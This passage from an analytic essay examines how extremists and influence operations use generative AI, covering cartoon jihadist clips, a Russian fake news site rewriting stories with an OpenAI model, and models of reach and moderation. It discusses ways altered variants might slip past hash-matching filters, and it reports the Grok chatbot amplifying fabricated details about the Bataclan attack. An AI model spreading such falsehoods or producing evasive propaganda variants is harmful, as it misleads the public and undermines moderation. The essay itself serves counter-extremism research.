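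*Fruit, Vegetable, and Brain Rot* (Pugnana, 2026) describes videos in which cartoon fruit and vegetables torture and kill one another. Some imitate Islamic State films, Mexican cartel videos or neo-Nazi imagery. In one, a carrot "caliph" tells his army that the Carrot State will rise again. Committed supporters did not make these videos, although the makers of two of them used hashtags that Islamic State supporters use on TikTok. Pugnana fears that such clips make cruelty seem funny and that the comments, where users explain the references, lead children to the real material. The second concern is easier to check, because researchers could follow the links and account names that people post in the comments.

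### Clips without a logo

Making a short video was already easy before generative AI. CapCut, an editing app from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, appeared in China in 2019 and has more than 700 million monthly users. It offers ready-made effects, transitions and filters, some of which use AI. The cartoon versions of Islamic State propaganda that ISD found were made with CapCut's filters.

In GNET's *Create, Share, and Support* (2026), Alessandro Bolpagni and Grazia Ludovica Giardini examine how Islamic State supporters use the video-editing app CapCut. They focus on what they call "no-brand" propaganda, heavily edited clips that show well-known jihadist figures or symbols without the logo of the Islamic State or of any supporter outlet. The clips follow current trends and appeal especially to young users. Supporters post them on TikTok and other networks, and also share them within CapCut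 itself.

Leaving out the logo gives moderators less to search for, but sympathisers can no longer see from it that the group's media office stands behind the message. The makers of unbranded clips seem willing to give up that authority to stay online and reach people who have never heard of the outlets. That choice makes sense for someone who has plenty of footage but trouble spreading it.

In *Mapping the pro-Islamic State (IS) ecosystem on TikTok*, Giardini and Bolpagni identified more than 270 accounts that actively shared the group's propaganda between January and October 2025, and used them to reconstruct a network of more than 100,000 users. The accounts sharing propaganda were nearly four times as numerous as those ISD found posting AI videos a year later, although ISD also counted fans and trolls. The comparison is loose because the two teams searched for different things, but generated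 videos look like a small part of the jihadist material on TikTok.

### Posters after Southport

Wells found AI-made propaganda more widespread on the far right, where people in Italy, Germany, France and Ireland have used it to support anti-immigration messages. Many of the groups involved are legal and nonviolent, so only some of this material comes from violent extremist movements.

The clearest use of AI images in a violent episode came in Britain in the summer of 2024, after a teenager murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport. False rumours spread that he was a Muslim asylum seeker, and riots followed in many towns. CREST describes one post with an AI-made image that got about 900,000 views. An anti-immigration Facebook group advertised a rally in Middlesbrough with a picture of a large crowd that did not exist, and someone used a music generator to make xenophobic songs.

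These examples show that one advantage of AI is speed. In the days after the murders, people wanted images of an event that almost nobody had photographed, so an archive could not supply them. But an amateur designer could also have made a poster in an hour, and the murders and the rumours drew the audience.

Tech Against Terrorism traced another set of AI-made protest posters to a TikTok account that had not existed before the attack. The posters quickly got 57,000 views, and the organisation linked their spread to coordinated bot networks. AI saved the account's owner perhaps a few hours of design work, but the account had no followers and still needed bots to find an audience.

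### A website that switched to AI

Nobody seems to have published a before-and-after study of a violent extremist movement that adopted AI. The closest test concerns DC Weekly, a site that a Russian influence operation ran as a fake American news outlet. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Generative propaganda*, which has the same title as the paper on India and Taiwan. They downloaded almost everything the site had published before the BBC exposed it in December 2023, and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November that year.

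Until 20 September 2023, the site copied articles word for word from other outlets, mostly the right-wing American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and replaced the source's name with its own. It then used an OpenAI model to rewrite stories, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the change because the model sometimes left notes in the published text. The notes also revealed some of the model's instructions, such as to be cynical about NATO, and showed that it scored articles by importance for the operators, presumably to help them decide which to use.

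After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Wack and colleagues measured the increase against earlier, busier months, because output had slumped in the two months just before the switch and using those as the baseline would have exaggerated the gain.

The range of topics also widened. The researchers measured this with entropy, which is higher when an article's text is spread more evenly over many topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, or about 55%. The site ran far more on guns and crime, and relatively less American domestic news. The war between Israel and Hamas began less than three weeks after the switch, but the increase in coverage of guns and crime remained after the researchers controlled for coverage of Israel and Ukraine.

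Researchers tested persuasiveness by showing articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from each period, to 880 Americans. In both periods, reading an article made people more likely to agree with its main claim. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could have been due to chance. Readers found the website equally credible whichever period the articles came from.

AI raised a real propaganda site's output without any detectable loss of quality. But the gain can't have come mainly from the lower cost of writing, because the site had been copying its articles for free. AI more likely gave the operators new sources. They had been limited to articles that already had the right slant, but now a model could add that slant to an ordinary news story. The researchers acknowledge that other changes in how the operators worked may also have contributed.

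The study did not measure audience size, so it can't give an elasticity of reach. Its description of the operation's purpose suggests that extra articles brought few extra readers. Most of the articles were there to make the site look like a normal newspaper. The operation's main purpose was to plant more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. Its reach came from a few carefully made lies that other people were willing to pass on. For example, tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of Congress, repeated the false claim that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts.

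The operation also recovered quickly. Within months of the BBC's report, similar sites that also used AI appeared under the names of other American cities. Generating a new newspaper around a fabricated story is much cheaper than building one by hand, so the operators lose less when one is exposed. A movement that loses websites or channels to takedowns would also be able to replace them more cheaply, but it would still have to rebuild its audience.

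Another Russian operation, Doppelganger, experimented with AI on fake news sites, but CyberScoop reports that Meta's analysts had not seen real users spread the sites much on its platforms.

### How good and how cheap

Machine-written text was good enough for DC Weekly's purpose, as it was in the expert survey by Baele, Elahe Naserian and Gabriel Katz, which used models much weaker than today's. Stanford HAI's *The Disinformation Machine* describes an experiment on ordinary readers with similar results. About a quarter of Americans agreed with a propagandist's claim without having read anything, compared with 47% after reading human-written propaganda and 43% after reading AI-written propaganda. When people edited the AI's instructions and threw out articles that missed the point, the AI did slightly better than the human writers, at nearly 53%.

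Selecting drafts takes time, however, and that cost determines how much AI saves. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, worked it out for short social media posts. AI is cheaper than human writing when

**(cost of reviewing a draft + cost of generating it) ÷ share of drafts that are usable < cost of writing a post by hand**

Suppose a worker earns $5 an hour and writes ten posts in that time, so each costs 50 cents. If he can prompt a model and check its drafts six times as fast as he can write, each draft costs about 8 cents in wages, plus perhaps a cent for computing. If three drafts in four are usable, a finished post costs about 12 cents, a saving of 75%.

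Musser did not know the true values, so he drew 10,000 combinations from plausible ranges. He used the wages of Russian troll farms, $1.41 to $9.53 an hour, and based reviewing speed on studies of programmers who used AI assistants. On average, AI saved money once a quarter of its drafts were usable, though that threshold could be anywhere from 12% to 51%. If three quarters were usable, a campaign of ten million posts would save about $3 million. Today's models are far more reliable than those of 2023, so the savings on writing should now be near the top of his range.

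But he counted only the cost of content. He notes that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than writing their posts. Cheaper writing therefore cuts only part of an operation's budget or, for a volunteer team, only part of the hours.

Musser also suggests why terrorists may adopt AI late instead of never. In the 2010s, analysts expected Russia to flood the West with deepfakes, but these stayed a minor part of its operations for years after the technology existed. AI-made images became common only when image generators became easy to use. Propagandists may keep using methods that work well enough until a new tool takes no effort to learn. If so, the slow adoption that Wells found in 2025 may already be ending, and the TikTok videos that ISD found, which were made from templates, look like an early sign.

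### Could variants defeat the filters?

Those alarmed about AI argue that easier production could also ease distribution, which the evidence suggests is the limit. AI might produce endless altered versions of a banned video, none of which would match a file that moderators already know. Hadley warned in 2023 that large-scale manipulation of images "could well destroy hash-sharing as a solution".

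In a hypothetical case, hash matching blocks 80 of every 100 uploads of known videos, and other checks remove half of the rest before anyone sees them, so 10 survive. If every upload looked new to the hash database, only the other checks would apply, and 50 would survive. Reach would be five times as large from the same number of uploads, a gain few teams could match just by producing material faster.

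Generated variants add less if simple edits already get past the filter. Hundreds of altered versions of the Christchurch video circulated in 2019, before these tools existed, and Ayad found supporters blurring logos by hand. Suppose such edits have already cut what hash matching catches from 80 uploads in 100 to 40, and half of the uploads it misses stay up. Then 30 survive today, and variants that hash matching never caught would raise that to 50, a gain of two thirds. Platforms also remove accounts, and removing an account that posted forty variants removes all forty. And a cartoon of a battle doesn't prove that the battle happened, which was much of the original film's purpose.

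In text, covert operations have often given themselves away by posting identical messages from many accounts or by using phrases that no native speaker would. Musser points out that language models avoid both mistakes. A network of fake accounts that used to be easy to find may therefore last longer.

There is little sign so far that extremists have used generative AI to get propaganda past moderation at scale. ISD thought that cartoon versions of Islamic State propaganda were getting past it, but could not explain why, and its example was 25 videos from one account. Nobody has published a comparison of how long remade videos and their originals stay online. The strongest warnings rest on evidence of faster production, which doesn't show whether the filters failed. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, calls generative AI a "force multiplier" for terrorist propaganda and points to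 news videos and faked audio produced in several languages within days of major events.

Platforms could settle the question from their own records, which show how many uploads hash matching stops each month and how many altered copies of each banned video their other systems find. If the number of uploads stopped by hash matching fell sharply while views of altered copies rose, Hadley's fear would have come true.

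### What moderators can do in reply

Classifiers can catch a variant that hash matching misses, because they try to recognise what a picture shows, such as a flag, a weapon or a famous face. *More is More* (Baele, Brace and Naserian, 2025) urges researchers to apply such software to extremists' images, in the way that they already analyse extremists' text, because the collections have become too large to go through by hand. Baele and Brace, who had warned in *AI Extremism* that AI could multiply propaganda, therefore also see a use for it in studying propaganda.

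Terrorist videos are so rare that even accurate recognition software can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose a platform receives ten million videos a day and 1,000 of them promote terrorism. A program that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags one innocent video in 1,000 will produce 950 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones. A person or a slower, more capable model must then sort through them. Recent AI should help most at this second stage, since a language model that can interpret video can assess the caption, hashtag and image together. Platforms publish little about how well their systems work, so outsiders can't tell whether platforms or extremists are gaining ground.

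Cartoons are harder for both people and machines to moderate. A cartoon of a carrot blowing up a potato contains no flag, real weapon or known face. Pugnana argues that a reviewer has to know the original propaganda to recognise the copy. Even then, the platform must decide whether a joke about the Islamic State promotes it, and better software won't make that decision easier.

The companies that sell AI tools could monitor them for misuse, but Musser's model suggests that this does little when propagandists can download a free alternative. If an open model were only 90% as reliable as a commercial one, even ideal monitoring would add less than $250,000 to the cost of ten million posts, because the propagandist would switch to the open model. Monitoring works better against people who won't bother to switch, which probably includes many of the teenagers using template apps.

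### The sceptics and the newest findings

Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin make the fullest sceptical case in CTC Sentinel. They divide a technology's appeal to terrorists into capability, availability and effect. They grant that generative AI makes propaganda faster and cheaper to produce and that almost anyone can get it, but they doubt its effect. They argue that people ignore most of what they see, judge the rest by what they already believe, and talk it over with friends. Everyone else can also produce more, including those who campaign against terrorism. They ask whether adding terrorist slop to the rest will make much difference to the threat.

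They describe terrorist use so far as "predominantly low-stakes, low-impact", a phrase from a July 2024 study by the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, a British research centre. That study was nearly two years old when their article appeared in May 2026, and video generators had improved greatly by then. Their article also came out four months before ISD's study, so it could not consider the TikTok videos.

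ISD's findings nevertheless fit Hegghammer's suggestion, which the three report in a footnote, that jihadists have no operational need for these tools. A movement with thousands of old films can post those, but a fan who wants to see a dead bomber at a football match wants footage of something that never happened, and AI is the only quick way to get it. Demand for generated content seems to come mostly from such fans.

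ISD calls the change a fundamental transformation, but it is referring to how jihadist propaganda looks and who makes it. It doesn't measure whether the movements gained members. CSIS, in its July 2026 report, expects propaganda to become cheaper but most of it to fail. These positions can all be true, but they differ on how much attention a small chance of a large effect deserves, since 5.4 million views of people celebrating mass murder could matter even if only one viewer in a million acts on them.

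Glazzard and his colleagues reply that attention is also limited. They note that leaders warned of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction and then of terrorist cyberattacks, while actual attackers used knives and vehicles. No one has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. But they add that terrorists have always quickly adopted new means of communication, from newspapers to television to social media, which makes their slow start with generative AI more significant. The warnings they think proved right came from researchers who worried in 2016 about live-streamed attacks. Live streaming let attackers reach an audience directly, without needing anyone to edit the film.

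## Putting a number on ten times more material

Estimating how much reach extra material adds requires a figure for views per video. ISD's September 2026 study of AI-made jihadist videos and Ayad's earlier survey of Islamic State supporters give totals for five collections.

| Collection | Platform | Total views | Videos | Views per video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made videos of jihadist attackers and ideologues | TikTok | 5.4 million | 150 | 36,000 |
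| Cartoon versions of official propaganda, one account | Probably TikTok | 137,000 | 25 | 5,500 |
| Snippets of official videos, one Bengali profile | Facebook | 359,000 | 8 | 44,900 |
| Videos supporting the Islamic State and similar groups, one account | Instagram | 709,000 | 90 | 7,900 |
| Videos cut mostly from official material, one outlet | Facebook | 600,000 | 126 | 4,800 |

Recycled clips rank both first and last in the table, so it doesn't show that either AI-made or archive clips do better. ISD's search for AI-made videos favoured popular ones. Steel, Ruths and colleagues (2025), in *Just Another Hour on TikTok*, avoided this bias by collecting nearly every still-available video from one hour of April 2024. Those videos averaged 2,533 views, and the most common view count was only about 100. ISD's average is 14 times higher. Greater appeal may explain some of that gap, but ISD's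 search method would have produced a gap even if jihadist clips did no better than other videos.

The Bengali profile also collected its views in one month, while the Facebook outlet took about four. View counts include people who watch twice, and each platform has its own rule for when to count a view. With so few videos, a single hit can change the average. One clip supplied 71,000 of the Bengali profile's 359,000 views. A TikTok user who remade Islamic State scenes with cartoon characters got 3,970 views for one video and 34,500 for another.

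The two AI-made collections average 5,500 and 36,000 views, and the other three range from 4,800 to 44,900. The simplest assumption is that an AI-generated clip gets about as many views as one made without AI, though the true figure could be several times higher or lower. If the assumption holds, AI helps a movement mainly by adding items, and the result depends on the elasticity of reach, which is how much reach grows as the number of items grows.

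### Ten times the material in three cases

In each case, the number of items rises tenfold while platforms go on moderating as they do now.

The Islamic State has a large group of supporters with an archive. Some of their viewers follow channels that already carry little except the movement's material. In the earlier example of such a channel, ten times the output raised the movement's share of what members saw by only a tenth. Viewers who come through a recommender feed should respond more. An elasticity of 0.5 seems fair for them, because supporters' clips compete with one another for the same interested strangers. At that elasticity, ten times the output brings 3.2 times the views. If two thirds of all views come from followers and one third from feeds, total reach grows to 1.8 times its current level, an elasticity of 0.25.

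The share of views that comes from followers is a guess. If it is nine tenths, the elasticity is about 0.1, and if it is half, about 0.33. The history of takedowns gives no reason to assume a much higher elasticity. When Islamic State supporters on Twitter tweeted more in early 2015, they got fewer retweets from one another, though suspensions explain much of that fall.

A small group that has almost nothing in its target language stands to gain more. *Beyond speculation* (2025), a study of machine-written text in multilingual disinformation, reports that some researchers think the information ecosystem naturally limits the harm, while others see overlooked risks in specific "longtail" contexts. A language with few translators and few moderators may well be such a context. A participant in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* had seen accounts use AI-made anime to reach speakers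 of one language with a fairly typical propaganda message.

Suppose this group goes from publishing five translated items a month to fifty. Up to twenty items, readers who had little before take up nearly all of the extra, and the elasticity is 0.9. From twenty to fifty, they have enough to read, and the elasticity drops to 0.2. Reach ends up 4.2 times as large, an average elasticity of about 0.6. The Bengali audience on Facebook suggests that the average could be higher. The two Kurdish accounts on TikTok, with fewer than 4,000 followers between them, suggest that it could be much lower. Even four times that Kurdish following would be smaller than the number of views one Bengali clip got in 18 hours.

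A lone supporter seeking views relies on the platform's feed to reach people. *Fifteen Seconds of Fame* (2022), a study of nearly two million political videos on TikTok, found that, compared with YouTube, views on TikTok depend less on an account's followers and more on a few viral hits. That gives someone with no followers a reason to upload as much as possible.

For a month in 2025, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues monitored 354 TikTok accounts that mass-produce AI videos (*Agentic AI Accounts*, 2025). None of the accounts was chosen for extremism. No account was among both the ten that posted most and the ten that drew the most views. The busiest account posted 374 videos, which got about 8.8 million views. The most viewed account got 98 million views while posting at most 104 new videos. The other nine of the ten busiest accounts posted between 104 and 187 videos each, and each account's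 new videos got between about 80,000 and about 10 million views in total. Across the active accounts, the correlation between uploads and views was only 0.20.

A correlation that low doesn't prove that volume hardly matters. In the invented feed described earlier, expected reach rises in proportion to uploads, yet luck alone would limit the correlation to roughly 0.6 among accounts that post at these rates, and differences in appeal would lower it further. The monthly totals also seem to include views of old videos. One account gained 19 million views in a month in which none of its listed videos passed 10,000. Still, the figures suggest that the choice of subject separates successful accounts from unsuccessful ones far more than the number of uploads does.

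Data on the same people before and after they use more AI would be better evidence. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) provides some from LinkedIn. The study used detection software to score how heavily AI had shaped each post, then compared the first and second halves of 44,936 users' posting histories. Users who raised their AI use posted 10.7% more often and still got 5.6% more reactions and comments per post. Those who cut their AI use also posted more often, by 4.5%, but got 6.4% less engagement per post. These are small changes among people writing legally about their careers, and a tenfold increase in propaganda could have very different effects.

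For the lone supporter, an elasticity of 0.7 allows for some of what the invented feed leaves out, such as viewers' boredom with near-identical clips and the removal of the rare hits. It also allows for the possibility that accounts are shut down sooner when they post more.

| Case | Elasticity (range) | Reach with 10 times the material (range) | Reach with 2.4 times the material |
|---|---|---|---|
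| Large group with an archive | 0.25 (0.1 to 0.4) | 1.8 times (1.3 to 2.5) | 1.2 times |
| Small group lacking speakers | 0.6 (0.3 to 0.9) | 4 times (2 to 8) | 1.7 times |
| Lone supporter | 0.7 (0.3 to 1) | 5 times (2 to 10) | 1.8 times |

The last column uses the increase that Wack and colleagues found at DC Weekly, the only measured gain for a real propaganda outlet. Video tools have become much better since 2023, so a determined supporter could now exceed that increase, but a tenfold rise is still a generous test.

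To get one number for a whole movement, suppose that 80 of every 100 views come from the established network, 5 from small-language outlets and 15 from lone supporters. If all three put out ten times as much material, the movement's reach becomes 2.4 times as large, with a range from 1.4 to 3.9. This estimate counts some gains twice, because lone supporters who all upload ten times as much take viewers from one another. A reasonable central estimate is that ten times the material doubles a large movement's reach, an elasticity of 0.3.

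### What else would double reach

Since 10 to the power 0.3 is about 2, a movement could match the effect of making ten times more material by doubling the views of each item, or the share of items that survives. Distribution often changes by much more than a factor of two, as it did for the Islamic State news outlet that took over a couple's Telegram channel.

Losses can be just as large. The median Islamic State account on Twitter, for example, fell from 177 followers to 14. If followers stand in for views, a supporter who tried to make up that loss by posting more would need about 4,700 times as much material at an elasticity of 0.3, which is implausible. At 0.7 he would need 37 times as much, which a machine could produce if his accounts lasted.

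The WhatsApp outlet has just over 5,000 subscribers, and its reserve channel has 2,000. If WhatsApp deleted the main channel, and everyone in the reserve already followed both, the outlet would lose 60% of its audience. At an elasticity of 0.3, it would have to produce about 21 times as much material to make up the loss, while persuading the other 3,000 subscribers to join the reserve channel beforehand would take a few reminders.

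A political campaign that used AI from the start showed the same pattern. DFRLab's *TikTok accounts use AI-generated videos to incite anti-government protests in Moldova* (2026) describes inauthentic accounts whose engagement ranged from very little to hundreds of thousands of views. Local influencers who had previously taken anti-EU and pro-Russian positions appeared to be involved, and they widened the campaign's reach by bringing an audience that already knew them, which the generated videos could not do alone.

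### From views to recruits

Doubling reach would not double recruitment. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) catalogued 112 pieces of AI-made content, of which 22 passed one million views. More than half of these had little or no potential for consequences. The most viewed item, with more than 11 million views, was a fake picture of a protest in Turkey. These examples show that a very large audience is a weak guide to harm, though they were not terrorist material.

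The experiments on exposure allow a rough calculation, if we again assume that willingness to use violence follows a bell curve and that the effect of 0.08 standard deviations is real and lasts. Among ordinary people, of whom one in 32,000 would otherwise act, the material would have to reach 79,000 new viewers to lead one more person to violence. Among sympathisers, of whom perhaps one in 1,000 would otherwise act, it would have to reach about 3,300, so reaching one new sympathiser would have about the same effect as reaching 24 ordinary people.

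If a movement gained 100,000 new viewers and a tenth of them were sympathisers, about four more people would cross the line. The true figure could be zero, or higher if viewers saw dozens of clips and each clip had a small effect. Most extra views would probably come from people who already watch, so there would be fewer new viewers than the rise in reach implies.

Crossing that line isn't the same as joining a group. The estimate that the radio station RTLM accounted for about a tenth of participants in the Rwandan genocide gives a rough and probably generous check on recruitment. If propaganda also accounts for a tenth of a banned movement's recruits, and the number it brings in doubles along with reach, recruitment rises by 10%. Someone who thinks propaganda decides half of all cases would expect a rise of 50%, but the research on friends and relatives makes that hard to defend. The exposure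 evidence supports a rise of between zero and about 10% at most. For a movement that gains 200 recruits a year, 10% means 20 more people.

### Assumptions that would flip the answer

The estimate for a large group would change from "some help" to "the alarmed side is right" if ten times the material gave the group at least five times the reach, or if AI brought in recruits by some means other than reach.

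| Assumption | Large group's reach with 10 times the material |
|---|---|
| As estimated above | 1.8 times |
| Altered copies defeat only the hash matching that simple edits don't already beat | 3 times |
| Altered copies defeat hash matching that works well today | 8.9 times |
| Feeds favour new clips so strongly that the elasticity is 0.8 | 6.3 times |

The second and third rows use the previous section's two survival examples, a rise from 30% to 50% and one from 10% to 50%. The estimate flips only if survival rises nearly threefold, which is possible only where moderation is already strict. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre that tests platforms by buying fake engagement, found that platforms removed just over half of the fake accounts it identified, the highest rate it has recorded. X removed far more than Instagram and TikTok, which took down only a small share. Those accounts sold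 likes and comments, and platforms police terrorist videos harder. But where most accounts stay up anyway, variants can't raise survival much.

Some disguises are also recognisable only to people who already know the movement, so they help it keep in touch with supporters but not win new ones. A participant in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* described images that hide fragments of terrorist propaganda in landscapes, so that moderators miss them but followers recognise them. Platforms could settle the matter by comparing how long originals, hand-edited copies and generated variants of the same film stay online, and how many views each gets before removal. Anyone outside the companies would have to track a sample of all three from the hour of posting, because a sample gathered later would include only copies that had not been removed.

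The estimate is more likely to fail because of feeds that favour novelty. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025), researchers ran automated accounts that imitated users interested in gaming, food or both. TikTok's feed showed them more matching videos than the baseline, most clearly for gaming. A feed that keeps showing people more of what they have watched can use a great many new clips. Stanusch and colleagues' earlier report, *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), found that volume can also fill search results. About a quarter of the top 30 TikTok results for hashtags such as #health and #history contained AI-made images, and accounts that mass-produce such material had posted over 80% of those. Few people produce videos in bulk for jihadist search terms, so a newcomer could dominate those results much more easily than the results for #health.

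Posts that get more views may be less useful for recruiting. In the LinkedIn study, length and a few other features accounted for 92% of the association between AI writing and engagement. Fewer web links accounted for about a third of it, and a post with a link got 17% less engagement than the same author's posts without one. Entertaining clips can draw viewers to more extreme communities elsewhere, but if TikTok and Facebook treat outside links as LinkedIn seems to, the clips that spread best are those that don't link to such communities.

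Measuring the effect of ten times more material requires views per clip from the same accounts before and after they increase their output. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) recorded public counts for 2,753 videos from 67 accounts every hour, and outsiders could use the same method to see whether a tenfold rise in uploads lowers views per clip. If views fell, only the platform's own logs could show whether the feed had stopped recommending the clips or viewers had stopped watching them.

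A chatbot that people trusted would leave the table unchanged, because it would affect what happens after somebody watches. Suppose a movement has 500,000 viewers and one in a hundred starts talking to its bot. At the rate in the earlier example, those 5,000 conversations would cause two attacks a year. If ten times the material doubled the number of viewers, the bot would cause four attacks a year. The extra material would then matter more than it does now, though most of the danger would come from the bot.

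People already trust mainstream chatbots, while a movement's own bot would have to earn that trust. In a 2025 briefing, Indicator reported that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had amplified fabricated details about the 2015 attack on the Bataclan concert hall in Paris, and that a survivor had to correct it. Spreading a falsehood about an attack is very different from recruiting people to carry one out. To measure the danger, researchers would need dated conversation records from many cases, including those of suspects who gave up their plans. Counts of how many people start talking to extremist bots, and how many come back after a week, would show whether such bots have an audience.

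### Where effort does most good

If a measure halves the amount of material that propagandists produce, the elasticities above imply that reach falls by 16% for the large group, 34% for the small group and 38% for the lone supporter. Halving the views of each item, or the share of items that survive, cuts reach by 50% in all three cases. To reduce reach equally, limits on AI models therefore have to cut production by much more than limits on distribution cut views or survival, and open models make limits on AI models easier to avoid.

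Restrictions are useful against lone supporters who rely on template apps. The companies behind those apps could block users from placing the faces of well-known attackers in a dance or a football crowd. Such a narrow filter would affect ordinary users little and remove much of what made those videos attractive.

Platforms can also limit the distribution of AI-generated material, as the streaming service Deezer does. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that AI-made tracks now make up more than half of Deezer's daily deliveries on peak days, and that by August 2026 the company had kept more than 42 million of them out of its recommendations. TikTok is far from being able to do the same. Stanusch and colleagues found no AI label or disclosure on 55% of the AI-made posts they collected, and TikTok had applied its own label to fewer than 1.4%. Even a perfect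 AI detector would miss recycled films, which drew as many views in Ayad's survey as most generated videos did in ISD's.

Moderation in small languages looks like the best use of extra money, because that is where cheap translation raises reach most and where platforms now remove the least. Ayad recommends more expert reviewers for smaller and less profitable languages, and greater effort against people who return after a ban. Speed matters as much as the number of reviewers. The Bengali clip that got 71,000 views in 18 hours would have reached much of its audience before a reviewer who checked once a day saw it. A few Bengali, Kurdish or Somali speakers who closely watch known supporters' accounts would probably do more than a larger team that waits for reports.

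Action across platforms offers the largest cut in reach, but it is harder to organise. If a network has equal audiences on three platforms, one of them removes it, and half of the lost audience moves to the other two, the network loses only a sixth of its total. If all three act on the same day, that audience loses most of the places it could move to. Ayad wants companies and police to continually repeat the coordinated operations of 2019 and 2024. WhatsApp groups in his survey shared administrators, and he found them through links on Facebook and Instagram, so an investigator who starts from one account can often map the rest before any are removed. Purges also drive committed supporters into places that investigators can't see, and police have to weigh that loss of visibility against the smaller audience.

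Work with people at risk affects whether sympathisers act, the stage where the estimate is least certain. It can't shrink a movement's audience, but halving the chance that a sympathiser acts would halve the number of attackers, however many people the propaganda reached. It would also still be useful if the trusted chatbot arrived, whereas removing videos would then do much less. The cost per person is high, so this work makes most sense for the few people already noticed by a teacher, a relative or the police, because one sympathiser counts for as much as two dozen casual viewers.
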